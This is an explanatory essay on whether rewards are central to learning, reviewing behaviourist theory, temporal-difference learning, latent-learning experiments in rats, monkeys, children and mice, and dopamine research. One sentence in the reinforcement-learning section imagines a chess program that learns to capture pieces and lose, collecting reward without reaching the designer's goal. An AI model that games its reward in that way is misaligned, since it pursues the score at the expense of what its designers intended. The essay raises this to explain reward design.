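# Reinforcement and learning without reward: can rewards and punishments be central to how autonomous agents learn?

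## What reinforcement is and what it would mean for it to be central

Reinforcement is a change in how likely a behaviour is, caused by the reward or punishment that followed it. A rat that gets a food pellet for pressing a lever presses it more often afterwards, and a rat that gets a shock presses it less. The idea comes from the study of animal learning around 1900. It later gave its name to reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science that trains programs and robots by scoring what they do with a single number, called a reward signal. A punishment is a negative reward. Psychologists often use "reinforcement" only for increases in a behaviour and "punishment" for whatever reduces it. Here "reinforcement" covers both, because computer scientists put reward and punishment on one scale.

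An autonomous agent is an animal, a robot or a program that chooses its own actions over time without step-by-step direction. Such agents can learn without reward by exploring, watching others, or predicting what will happen next and checking the result. Whether reinforcement is central to their learning depends on how much they learn in these other ways. Researchers have argued over this for about a century, partly because they have meant different things by "central".

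### The law of effect and operant conditioning

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by a simple movement, such as pulling a cord. A cat would scratch, claw and bite until it hit on the right movement by accident. Over repeated trials the useless movements dropped out and the cat escaped sooner. *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911) draws the law of effect from experiments like this. Under this law, when an animal responds to a situation in several ways, the responses closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation, and so more likely to recur, while those closely followed by discomfort become less firmly connected. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change.

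Thorndike's law of effect would be empty if "satisfying" just meant "whatever the animal repeats", but he defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. An experimenter can therefore find out what satisfies a cat in one setting and use that to predict what it will learn in another. Thorndike also thought that learning depended heavily on how soon the satisfying state followed the act. Given four boxes whose doors opened one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after a cat turned a button, he expected the cat to master the first box fastest and almost certainly never to master the last.

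The law of effect does not allow for knowledge that is not yet a tendency to act. On Thorndike's account, as the psychologist Eliot Hearst describes it, the outcome stamps in a bond between a situation and a response. The animal comes to "feel like" turning the button when it is in the box, but it does not connect the button with food or come to expect anything.

Thorndike allowed for some learning without reward, because under his law of exercise, repetition alone strengthens a response. But he claimed that exercise and effect together "account for all learning", and he tried to reduce imitation, reasoning and a child's first words to these two laws. Both laws work on responses that the animal actually makes. Thorndike therefore ruled out an animal's learning how the world is laid out separately from any habit of responding to it.

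B. F. Skinner, the most influential of the later behaviourists, kept the principle but dropped much of the theory. He distrusted talk of connections inside the animal and studied how consequences select among the things an animal does spontaneously. This process is called operant conditioning because the behaviour operates on the animal's surroundings. He mainly used a chamber in which a rat could press a lever or a pigeon could peck a key for long periods, while a set rule determined when food arrived.

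In *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard computing textbook on the subject, Sutton and Barto (2018) repeat Skinner's story of teaching a pigeon to bowl. He and his colleagues planned to reward the bird when it swiped at a wooden ball with its beak, but they waited a long time and it never did. They then rewarded it for merely looking at the ball, and after that for movements closer and closer to a swipe. Within minutes the ball was bouncing off the walls. Skinner called the method shaping. Reward worked here, but it can only strengthen behaviour that occurs in the first place, so the trainers had to find intermediate steps to reward.

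### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning in computing reduces learning to a loop of three signals. At each step the agent observes a state, which is its current situation, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a reward and a new state. Sutton and Barto give the example of an office robot that collects empty drink cans. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. The agent's task is to find the way of acting that brings the most reward in the long run, which may mean giving up a can now to avoid a rescue later.

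According to Sutton and Barto, reinforcement learning is most distinguished by a training signal that evaluates the action the agent took rather than giving the correct one. A teacher who says "turn left" gives the correct answer whatever the pupil did. A learner that receives a score of 0.6 for turning right doesn't know whether turning left would have scored higher, so it has to try turning left to find out.

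In one simulation, learners played 2,000 slot machines for 1,000 plays each. Each machine had ten levers that paid different average amounts. A learner that always pulled the lever with the best record so far settled at a reward of about 1 per play, compared with a possible 1.55 or so. It found the best lever on only about a third of the machines. On the rest, an unlucky first try led it to avoid that lever. Learners that occasionally pulled a lever at random did better in the long run.

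The textbook describes reward in two slightly different ways. In one, reward is a quantity, and the agent's goal is to collect as much of it as possible. In the other, which is addressed to the designer, reward is a way to tell the robot which result the designer wants. The two descriptions amount to much the same thing for a can-collecting robot, but they differ when the designer has chosen the reward values badly. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game, collecting a lot of reward without achieving the result the designer wanted.

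### Necessary, sufficient, or most of the work

The statement that reward is central to learning can express at least three different claims, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

A single clear case of latent learning would refute the claim that reward is necessary for learning. Latent learning takes place without reward and shows in behaviour only when there is a reason to use it. The psychologist Edward Tolman argued that his rats learned mazes in this way. His argument depends on the learning–performance distinction, the difference between what a learner knows and what it currently does. A hungry rat that has learned where the food is will run to it faster than a rat that has just eaten, though both may know the way equally well. Reinforcement is by definition a change in behaviour, so when a rewarded rat runs straight to the food, the reward may have taught it the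 route or may have given it a reason to use a route it already knew.

A different claim is that reward is sufficient, meaning that a capable enough learner, given enough experience, could acquire any ability we care about by pursuing reward alone. The "Reward is enough" hypothesis is the best-known form of this claim. Latent learning does not count against it, because an animal might learn without reward something that reward could also have taught it. A counterexample would be an ability that no amount of reward could produce without help from another source. Whether an ability qualifies depends largely on what counts as help. If the pigeon's eyesight, its inborn habit of pecking and the trainers' choice of steps don't count, sufficiency is easier to defend, but the claim is weaker.

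Another claim is that reward accounts for most of what agents learn in practice. This claim is about proportion, so it could be true even if some latent learning occurs, and false even if reward would be sufficient given unlimited time. It is probably the claim that matters most to anyone training an agent, since experience takes time and money to gather. Whether it is true depends largely on how much information a reward carries. A chess program that receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else gets one informative number for a whole game, and has to use it to assign credit to every move it made. The positions it passes through contain far more information, and a learner that can use them without waiting for a score has an advantage.

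### Rewards and prediction errors

A reward is a score for what the learner did, whereas a prediction error is the difference between what the learner expected and what happened. Someone who expects a door to be locked and finds it open has made a prediction error, whether or not they wanted to go through. The two are easy to confuse because the best-known learning rules use errors in predicting reward. An early example is the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, which describes how an animal learns that one event signals another, as when a tone comes before food. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reinforcement Learning* explains that the model uses the difference between the predicted and obtained outcomes as its teaching signal.

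The central rule of modern reinforcement learning extends this to chains of events. It is the temporal-difference update:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the learner has just left and s′ (read "s prime") is the state it has just reached. V(s) is the value of s, the learner's current estimate of all the reward still to come from there, and r is the reward it received in moving from s to s′. The discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step further off is worth nine tenths as much. The step size α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much each update changes the estimate. The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old value on the left.

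The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference error. It is the difference between the learner's earlier estimate, V(s), and r + γV(s′), a better-informed estimate of the same thing made after taking a step. Sutton and Barto compare this to driving home. You leave the office expecting a 30-minute journey. After 25 minutes you are stuck in a jam and think you need 25 more. You can conclude that 30 minutes was too low before you get home.

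Recordings from the brain suggest that something similar happens in mammals. In experiments from the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's laboratory, monkeys pressed a lever after a light came on and received a drop of apple juice. Early in training, many of the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and learning, fired when the juice arrived. With practice, they fired at the light instead and stopped responding to the juice. When a monkey made a mistake and no juice came, many of these neurons fired less than normal at about the time the juice was due. This is how a signal for errors in predicting reward should behave, whereas a signal for reward itself would have kept responding to the juice. Sutton and Barto accordingly distinguish the reward signal from the signal that drives learning.

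So a fully expected reward teaches such a learner nothing new. Its prediction error is still about reward, but a learner can also have a prediction error that doesn't involve reward, by comparing the place it expected to reach next with the place it reached. Sutton and Barto point out that an agent can learn which state follows which in this way, and build something like a map, even if it never finds a reward while exploring.

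### A corridor with food at the end

A small example shows how much depends on the kind of error. An agent walks along a corridor of four places, always in the same direction, and leaving the fourth place ends the trip. At first there is nothing at the end, but later there is food worth a reward of 1. In this example, α = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and every value starts at 0.

A model-free learner stores only how good its actions have proved, not what they lead to. In this corridor each place allows only one action, so the learner needs one value per place, which it revises by the temporal-difference update. While there is no food, every reward and every value is 0, so every error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the values stay at 0 however many times the agent walks the corridor.

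On the first trip with food, the errors at the first three places are still zero, because each leads only to another place with a value of 0. Only the fourth place's value changes, to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. On the second trip, the third place leads to a place worth 0.5, so its value rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Each further trip extends the food's effect back by one place.

| Rewarded trips | First place | Second place | Third place | Fourth place |
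|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.604 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| Correct value | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The first place stays at 0 until the fourth rewarded trip, and after ten it is still well short of the correct 0.729.

A model-based learner stores what leads to what and uses that knowledge to plan. On its unrewarded trips, it can record that the first place leads to the second, the second to the third, and so on. After one meal, it also knows that leaving the fourth place brings a reward of 1. It can then calculate the value of the first place as 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.729 without taking another step. The two learners behaved identically before the food appeared, so an observer could not have told which one knew the corridor.

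We can therefore test for latent learning by looking at what the learner does when reward first appears, before it has had time to learn from that reward. *Phasor Agents* (Trappe, 2026), a small-scale study of an unusual kind of artificial network, measures latent learning as immediate competence when reward begins after a period of unrewarded exploration. The model-free learner in the corridor cannot pass this test.

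An eligibility trace can speed up the model-free learner. It is a fading record of the places an agent has recently visited, and it lets a single error update all of them at once, the latest most strongly. If the trace keeps 81% of its strength at each step, the first meal immediately raises the value of the first place to about 0.27. This is a large gain, and it shows that model-free learning doesn't always have to pass value back one place at a time. But the trace doesn't help the agent learn from the unrewarded trips, because the error on those trips is zero and the values don't change.

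The corridor somewhat favors the model-based learner, since nothing in it is uncertain and planning takes no effort, but the advantage remains in a larger test. Sutton and Barto ran a family of learners called Dyna through a maze of 47 places with a reward only at the goal. Each learner updated its values from real steps, and some also replayed remembered steps from a stored model between moves. The learner with no replay needed about 25 trips to reach near-best performance. With five replayed steps for every real one it needed about five trips, and with fifty it needed about three. The reward was available from the start, so this does not demonstrate latent learning. It is still relevant to how much learning depends on reward, because the learners met the same reward at the same goal and differed only in how much they used their knowledge of what leads to what. A stored model can also mislead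 a learner when the maze changes, because the learner keeps planning to use a path that no longer exists until experience corrects the model.

The successor representation lies between the two kinds of learner. A learner that uses it stores, for each place, how often it can expect to visit every other place from there, counting later visits for less. In the corridor, the entry linking the first place to the fourth is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The learner can learn these entries without food, using an update of the same form as the temporal-difference rule but with visits in place of reward. It calculates the value of a place by multiplying the expected visits to each other place by the reward found there and adding up the results. After enough unrewarded trips, a single meal therefore brings the value of the first place close to 0.729.

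The agent learns the entries as slowly as before. Ten trips bring the entry for the first place to about 0.60, just as ten meals did for the value in the table, but the agent can make all those trips before there is anything to eat. The method's weakness is that the entries describe where the agent has tended to go. If someone blocks the corridor and opens a side door, the agent has to walk the new route to correct them, whereas a model-based learner can change one link and plan again.

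Animals seem to learn in more than one of these ways. Sutton and Barto describe a 1981 experiment in which Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then took the lever away, gave the rats free pellets, and injected some of them with a drug that causes nausea, until those rats refused the pellets. A day later they returned the lever, but pressing it no longer delivered anything. The rats that had been ill pressed significantly less than the others from the start, even though they had never been sick after pressing the lever. A learner that stored only how good pressing had been would have kept pressing until new experience taught it otherwise, so these rats seem to have known that the lever led to pellets and combined that with their new dislike of pellets. This is the usual reading, though not every psychologist accepts it.

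In a follow-up the next year, Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets before the illness cut their pressing sharply, while rats that had earned 500 hardly changed and, if anything, pressed slightly more. On the usual interpretation, the behaviour began as planning and became habit with repetition, and habit is the form of learning that the law of effect describes best.

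## Experiments on learning without reward in animals and children

Adams and Dickinson's rats knew that the lever led to sugar pellets, but they had learned this while earning pellets. To test whether animals learn without reward, an experimenter has to first give them experience without reward, and later give them a reason to use it.

### Hungry rats in empty mazes

Hugh Blodgett ran the first important experiment of this kind in 1929 at the University of California, where Tolman worked. His hungry rats made one trip a day through a maze of six T-shaped junctions, each with one arm that led onward and one that was a blind alley. Some rats found food at the end from the first day. Others found an empty box for six days and ate later in their home cages. According to Croake's (1973) review of the field, *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, these rats were entering as many blind alleys on the seventh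 day as on the first. Blodgett then put food in the end box, and almost at once they entered as few blind alleys as the rats that had eaten there all along.

Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a maze of 14 junctions and three groups of hungry rats. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and the third found none at first but did later. Textbooks differ on the day the food appeared, but Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*, a handout that redraws the original graph, puts it on day 11. Each rat ran the maze once a day and reached any food only at the end, so the food could not affect the third group's errors until day 12. That day, their errors fell sharply, to about the level of the rats that had always found food. According to Ormrod (2008), the late-fed rats then did better than the always-fed group.

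Tolman argued that a single meal could not have taught a rat 14 turns. The rat must have learned the layout on its unrewarded trips, and the food gave it a reason to use what it knew. The simplest model-free learner, like the one in the corridor, would fail this test.

The rats almost certainly knew a good deal about the maze by day 11, but it is less clear whether they had learned it without reward. Ormrod notes that the rats that never found food also improved somewhat, so something other than food was changing their behaviour.

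Leaving the maze may have been a reward, because at the end of each trip an experimenter lifted the rat out of the last box and eventually took it to a cage where it would eat. Croake raises this objection against a related experiment, in which the end box was always the last thing a rat saw before its release. Getting out of blind alleys may also have been a reward. Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl let rats explore a copy of Blodgett's maze for two days after 28 hours without food. The maze held no food or water, yet the rats came to avoid the blind alleys. MacCorquodale and Meehl concluded that escape from a dead end had reinforced the correct turns.

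Jonson's doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957), describes another weakness of the design. By day 11 the always-fed and late-fed rats may differ in hunger and handling as well as in reward. A control group that has never seen the maze would differ in even more ways, and practice in another maze could teach it turns that interfere with learning the new ones. Free exploration avoids much of this problem, since control rats can spend the same number of hours exploring somewhere else.

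### How reinforcement theorists explained the sudden drop

Clark Hull of Yale, the leading reinforcement theorist of the period, at first treated the tendency to make a response as the product of two quantities. *Kenneth Spence*, a set of teaching notes from UTEP, lists them as drive, a state such as hunger, and habit strength, which depends mainly on how many times the response has been reinforced. Because one meal adds only one reinforcement, the late-fed rats should, on this theory, have improved gradually, as the always-fed rats had.

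Hull later added a third quantity, incentive, which is the value the animal places on the outcome:

E = D × H × K

Here E is the tendency to respond, D is drive, H is habit strength and K is incentive. Suppose that D is 1 and that some weak reward, such as leaving the maze, has built a habit strength of 0.5 for the correct turn and 0.4 for the blind alley. With an empty end box, K might be only 0.1. The two tendencies are then 0.05 and 0.04, and ordinary variation in behaviour could easily hide the difference. If one meal raises K to 1, the tendencies become 0.5 and 0.4, so the gap is ten times as wide at every junction in the maze even though the habit strengths have not changed.

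This explains the sudden drop but somewhat weakens the original theory. K changes what the rat does but not what it has learned, so Hull had in effect built the learning–performance distinction into his equation. Croake points out that Hull still needed some reward during the early trips to create the habits. Meehl and MacCorquodale offered a similar account. In Jonson's summary, unrewarded trips make the tendency to take the correct turn slightly stronger than the tendency to take the wrong one. Finding food then attaches a new food drive to the sights and smells of the maze, which multiplies the difference.

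Hull's ally Kenneth Spence went further in his theory of how animals learn responses that earn rewards. He held that habit strength depends on how often the animal has made the response, whether or not a reward followed, and that reward affects only incentive. By the 1950s, therefore, a leading reinforcement theorist agreed with Tolman that food on day 11 had changed the rats' performance. But Spence still thought the rats had learned a set of habits, while Tolman thought they had learned a map.

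Textbooks often treat these two disputes as one. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) examined 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004. Jensen found persistent errors, including the claims that the maze experiments proved beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement, that behavioural theories could not explain the results, and that a mental map is the only remaining explanation. Jensen also considers it an error to say Skinner held that reinforcement is necessary for learning.

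The evidence for cognitive maps is weaker than the evidence for latent learning. In Tolman's best-known test of a map, the sunburst maze of 1946, he and his colleagues trained 56 rats to reach food by a winding path, then blocked it and offered a fan of new paths to see whether the rats would pick a shortcut. A lamp behind the food was the only light in the room, so a rat could have gone the right way just by heading for the lamp. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis, finds that the result replicates poorly and finds little evidence for shortcutting. This doesn't undermine latent learning, because a rat can know which turn leads to which box without being able to work out a route it has never taken.

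### The replication record

Donald Thistlethwaite reviewed the experiments in 1951, citing 76 references. He concluded that latent learning was real and sorted the experiments into four designs. Croake later used the same four designs, and the table counts the studies that Croake lists under each.

| What the rats did before the test | Found latent learning | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Made unrewarded trips, then found food | 6 | 2 |
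| Explored freely, then found food | 9 | 2 |
| Passed food or water while full | 6 | 2 |
| Passed food while thirsty, or water while hungry | 6 | 11 |

The counts are a rough guide. One study appears in both columns of the last row because its author obtained both results. Another, by Karn and Porter, is counted as a success although its differences were not statistically significant. Croake also tends to explain failures after the fact. Two teams failed to repeat Blodgett's result, and the suggested reason is that they used dry food, whereas Blodgett had used wet mash, which relieves both hunger and thirst. That may be right, but a sympathetic reviewer can find such a reason for almost any failure, and Croake had published a positive result of his own.

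Even so, the failures mostly come from experiments where a strong need was directing the rat towards something else. Spence and Lippitt trained thirsty rats in a maze with water on one side and food on the other, and when they made the rats hungry instead, the rats kept going to the water. E. L. Walker repeated the procedure with an extra step. After ten days, 95% of his thirsty rats were choosing the water side. He then removed the water and let them run for seven more days, until they chose each side half the time. When he made them hungry, they went to the food significantly more often than chance. They had apparently learned where the food was while looking for water, but a well-rewarded habit had kept this from showing.

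Strong motivation may also reduce what an animal notices. Croake suggests that some thirsty rats were too preoccupied with water to register the food. If so, reward can interfere with learning about anything the animal doesn't currently need. There is some support for this in the experiments with rats that were already full, because in six of the eight the rats learned where the food or water was.

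Learning without reward may not occur in all animals. James and Woodruff gave 65 earthworms unrewarded experience in a runway and a T-maze. When a reward appeared, the worms showed no sign of having learned anything from that experience.

### Ruling out a hidden reward

In the strongest maze experiments, any hidden reward would have been the same for every choice. In 1931 George Haney let rats explore a maze for 72 hours over four nights, and fed them in their cages by day. Control rats spent the nights in a rectangular passage with no blind alleys. When both groups later ran the maze for food, the rats that had explored it at first made half as many errors as the controls, and they kept an advantage throughout the 18 days of testing.

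Haney's rats might still have come to like the end box. Claude Buxton dealt with this in 1940 by using many different points to put rats into a 12-junction maze and take them out, so that no single place could become the way out. After three nights he put each hungry rat in the end box, let it eat a few bites, and then moved it to the start. The rats that had explored the maze were better at finding their way back to the food than those that had not.

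John Seward's 1949 experiments used a simpler maze with two arms, each ending in a different box. His rats explored it for half an hour on each of three days. On the fourth day they explored for three more minutes and then waited about 25 minutes. Seward then placed them by hand in one of the two boxes, where they found food, and afterward put them at the start of the maze. Most went to the side where they had just eaten, while control rats that had eaten in the box but never explored the maze chose at random.

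Before the test, no rat in Seward's experiment had turned towards a side and found food there. Exploring the maze and leaving it may both have been pleasant, but neither could have favoured the arm that would later hold food, because the rats didn't yet know which arm that was. They had to combine two things they had learned separately: that a turn led to a certain box, and that the box now contained food. Croake obtained a similar result with punishment in 1971. After rats received an electric shock in a copy of one end box, most ran to the opposite side of the maze.

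These results depended on what the rats could see and feel. When Seward removed the cues either inside the maze or in the room around it, the rats chose no better than chance. R. W. Leeper, and later Denny and Davis, found no latent learning in similar tests. Denny and Davis's two boxes differed mainly in colour and width, so their rats may not have been able to tell them apart.

Jonson tested a rival explanation of latent learning, that rats exploring a maze grow tired of its blind alleys. He first reproduced the usual effect with 21 rats. Those that explored a maze with blind alleys for six hours did better when food appeared than those that had stayed in a smaller maze. But the advantage disappeared when the rats had explored only the correct path, and also when the maze had no blind alleys and many routes led to the food. Jonson concluded that latent learning comes from avoiding blind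 alleys rather than from learning a map.

This is a reasonable account of many of the older mazes, where avoiding dead ends is most of the task. It is less convincing as an argument against maps in general. The rats that had explored only the correct path were tested in a maze with blind alleys they had never seen. In the maze without blind alleys, almost any route worked, so knowing the layout had little value. The explanation also doesn't cover Seward's maze, where both arms ended in a box and the rats chose the one that had since become valuable to them.

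Sensory preconditioning experiments test for learning without a maze. In 1939 W. J. Brogden presented a bell and a light together to dogs 200 times, with nothing following. He then paired one of the two with a shock to the paw until the dog lifted its leg at that signal. These dogs often lifted their legs at the other signal too, although it had never preceded a shock. Dogs that had not experienced the bell and light together rarely did. Later researchers added controls in which animals were exposed to the two signals separately. The first stage requires no response from the animal and gives it nothing for making one, so it is hard to see what a reward could have strengthened. The procedure shows only that animals associate two events, a much smaller achievement than learning a maze, but that is enough to refute the claim that all learning needs reward.

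### Monkeys and latches

Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer (1950), in *Learning Motivated by a Manipulation Drive*, put an assembled mechanical puzzle made of latches in the cages of four rhesus monkeys for 12 days. Opening it gave the monkeys neither food nor access to anything else. Four other monkeys had the same puzzle already taken apart. In later tests, the monkeys that had practised opened the puzzle far more efficiently than the others. Putting food in the puzzle then made their performance worse.

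The researchers proposed that the monkeys were motivated by handling and solving the puzzle itself. This would now be called an intrinsic reward, one that the agent generates for itself, for example for novelty or improved prediction. The monkeys clearly learned without food, but it is doubtful that they learned without reward, because if the reward was intrinsic, success with a latch reinforced the movements that opened it.

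The same account could cover the rats, since they explored mazes without being made to. But a theory can't be tested if it explains every case of learning by an internal reward and infers that reward only from the learning itself. Thorndike avoided this problem by identifying satisfying things independently of learning. An intrinsic reward can meet his standard if an animal will work for it in some other setting, as monkeys will for a chance to look out of a window. In Seward's maze, an intrinsic reward for exploring would explain why the rats went into both arms, but not how they chose correctly between them.

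### Children and the inflatable doll

Albert Bandura's *Influence of Models' Reinforcement Contingencies on the Acquisition of Imitative Responses* (1965) separated learning from performance in 66 nursery-school children. Each child watched one of three versions of a short film in which an adult attacked an inflatable doll in unusual ways, such as hitting it with a mallet, while saying distinctive phrases. In one version, a second adult then praised the attacker and gave him sweets and drinks. In another, the second adult scolded and spanked him. The third version ended after the attack.

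The child then spent ten minutes alone in a room with a similar doll and other toys. Children who had seen the attacker punished copied fewer of his actions than the other children did, and boys copied more than girls. An experimenter then came back and offered stickers and fruit juice for each action the child could reproduce. The differences between the children who had seen different films disappeared, and the gap between boys and girls nearly closed.

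The children who had seen the punishment had therefore learned as much as the others but had held back from acting on it. The consequences could not have influenced what the children paid attention to, because they came at the end of the film, after the children had seen every action. The juice only led the children to show what they already knew. It could not have taught them the actions, because they produced them on request.

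The children in Bandura's study saw one short film and took the test minutes later. They copied simple movements they were already physically able to make, so the study doesn't show whether watching would be enough to learn a skill that takes practice. Also, the adult in the film, not the child, was rewarded or punished. Still, the result is hard to fit into Thorndike's theory, in which learners must make a response before its effects can strengthen it. The children learned by watching, and seeing the adult punished changed only how much of what they had learned they were willing to show.

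### Mice in a labyrinth

Most maze experiments force an animal to make one trip at a time and measure a handful of choices a day. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a Labyrinth Show Rapid Learning, Sudden Insight, and Efficient Exploration*, let mice come and go as they liked. A tunnel connected each mouse's cage to a maze that forked six times in succession, giving 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. For ten thirsty mice, one dead end held a water spout. Ten others were not thirsty and found no reward in the maze. Each mouse had access to the maze for one night, in the dark.

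A mouse in the maze made about 2,000 turning decisions an hour. After about ten drinks, the thirsty mice had learned to run directly to the water. By one estimate, this is roughly a thousand times faster than learning in the usual laboratory task, where a mouse repeatedly chooses between two options and often needs thousands of rewarded trials. Several mice improved abruptly, from one minute to the next, and began taking long, direct paths to the water from distant parts of the maze.

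The mice with no reward also explored the maze at length. Very early in the night, mice could run straight home from deep in the maze, though no one had trained them on that route. A model-free learner would need repeated trips to learn the route, even if getting home is rewarding to a mouse.

This is limited evidence of latent learning. Simple rules about which way to turn next, with no memory of the whole maze, accounted for most of how the mice explored, so wide exploration alone is not evidence of a mental map. The researchers also didn't make the unrewarded mice thirsty afterwards to see whether they would find water faster than mice new to the maze. The study is better evidence about how much of what mice learn comes from reward. If ten drinks are enough to learn a route through six forks, the mice probably get much more of the information from a night of free movement than from the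 drinks. Their slow learning in standard tasks may be due more to the tasks than to the mice.

### Changes in the visual cortex with and without reward

Brain recordings can detect changes before an animal has any reason to act on what it has learned. In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) recorded about 20,000 to 90,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice running on a ball through virtual corridors. One group ran through two corridors whose walls showed different natural textures, such as leaves in one and circles in the other, and could get water in one of them. After about two weeks, these mice licked in anticipation only in that corridor. A second group ran through the same corridors for similar periods but never got water. A third saw only striped patterns, called gratings, to control for the experience of running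 in virtual reality.

The researchers measured how well each neuron told the corridors apart by a selectivity index:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / ((σ₁ + σ₂) / 2)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average responses in the two corridors, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations, which measure how much its responses vary from trial to trial. A neuron counted as selective if d′ was at least 0.3 or at most −0.3. After training, many more neurons were selective in the medial higher visual areas, regions near the brain's midline that process visual information beyond its first stage in the cortex. The increase was similar with and without water, and it did not occur in the mice that had seen only gratings.

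The researchers then added a corridor with a different section of the same leaf photograph, and gave no water in it. The rewarded mice eventually stopped licking there, showing that they could tell the two patches of leaves apart. Neural responses to the two patches had become more distinct in these mice, and also in the mice that never got water.

A hidden reward cannot easily explain this. The mice ran in both corridors, so even if they enjoyed running, the enjoyment gave them no signal for telling the two textures apart. The groups were small, with four rewarded mice and nine unrewarded ones in the main comparison. Only the rewarded mice were short of water, but the same changes appeared in both groups despite this difference, which makes the case for learning without reward somewhat stronger.

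Zhong and colleagues did find one signal that appeared only in the rewarded mice. The activity of some neurons in the anterior visual areas built up in the rewarded corridor and dropped when the water came. It began to rise several seconds before the first lick, and in the new leaf corridor it was higher on trials when the mouse went on to lick. This signal looks like a prediction of reward.

Changes in neurons don't necessarily help an animal do anything, so the researchers tested behaviour in a separate experiment. Eleven mice ran through two textured corridors for ten days without reward, seven ran through corridors with gratings, and five had neither experience. All of them then trained for five days to lick for water in one of two textured corridors. The mice that had already seen the textures began to tell the corridors apart on the first day they had to lick to get the water, while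 the others did not. By the fifth day all three groups did well.

Unrewarded experience helped these mice early on but made little difference to their final performance. They still needed water rewards to learn which corridor had water. Comparison with the gratings group shows that the benefit came from experience with the particular textures, not from familiarity with the apparatus. With 23 mice in all, the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the pattern is the same as in Haney's maze, and here a change in the brain may explain it.

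### A conflicting result in the primary visual cortex

Henschke, Dylda and colleagues (2020) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex*. They showed mice a single grating for 15 minutes a day over five days and recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex, or V1, where visual information first reaches the cortex. In mice that earned water in a virtual corridor lined with the grating, the proportion of neurons selective for that grating rose, and a statistical decoder became about 10 percentage points more accurate at identifying the grating from the neurons' activity. The proportion didn't change significantly in mice that ran through the same corridor without water, and it fell in mice that watched the grating on a screen without water.

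Much of the conflict arises because the two studies recorded different parts of the brain. The large changes that Zhong and colleagues found without reward were in the medial areas, while the overall share of selective neurons in V1 changed little. Henschke and colleagues recorded only V1, and the two studies roughly agree on what happens there without reward.

The two studies disagree about V1 with reward. The selective share rose in one and hardly changed in the other. Brain area cannot explain the difference, but the stimuli might. V1 neurons already respond to something close to a grating at a particular angle, whereas telling two natural textures apart depends on combinations of features that later areas handle better. The mice in the 2025 study also trained for about two weeks instead of five short sessions. Henschke and colleagues tested responses to four gratings on a screen before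 and after training, while Zhong and colleagues compared responses to the two corridors as the mice ran through them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that differences in task or measurement explain the mixed results in V1. Choosing between these explanations would require varying the factors one at a time, for example by training mice on gratings and recording V1 and the medial areas together.

The earlier V1 studies that Henschke and colleagues cite also disagree. Several found stronger responses after days of unrewarded exposure to one stimulus, and others found weaker ones. The V1 results therefore don't firmly support either side.

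In one of their control groups, mice received water at random moments while the grating was displayed, regardless of what they were doing. Their neurons also became more selective for the grating. The water may have signalled that something in view was worth attention, a role for reward in learning that the law of effect doesn't describe.

### Dopamine signals that do not track reward

Schultz's recordings suggested that dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting reward. If that were all they did, dopamine would drive learning only about reward. In *Dopamine Transients Are Sufficient and Necessary for Acquisition of Model-Based Associations*, Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017) tested this in rats with a version of sensory preconditioning.

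The rats first learned that one neutral signal, A, came before another, X. The experimenters then presented A together with a new signal, C, again followed by X. Rats normally learn little about C in this arrangement, an effect called blocking, because A already predicts X and so X is not surprising. In some rats, the experimenters used light to activate dopamine neurons briefly just as X began. The experiment had not yet included any reward. Later they paired X with food, and finally they presented C by itself. The rats with the added dopamine went to the food cup during C more than the control rats did, so they seem to have learned that C led to X.

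When the researchers made the food unpleasant to the rats, the rats responded less to C. They were apparently expecting the food itself, because if the dopamine had simply made C seem good, that stored value would not have changed with the food. In another experiment, the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons while rats were learning that one neutral signal followed another, and this weakened the learning. This suggests that the role of dopamine in such learning is not just an effect of artificial activation. Ordinary dopamine activity therefore seems to help animals learn what leads to what, including when nothing valuable is involved.

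*Dopaminergic Action Prediction Errors Serve as a Value-Free Teaching Signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a different exception. Mice heard a burst of tones and went left or right for water, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or mostly low. The researchers measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the rear part of a deep brain structure that helps to select actions. Dopamine there rose when the mouse moved, and rose less as that movement became more predictable in that situation, but it did not follow the value of the outcome.

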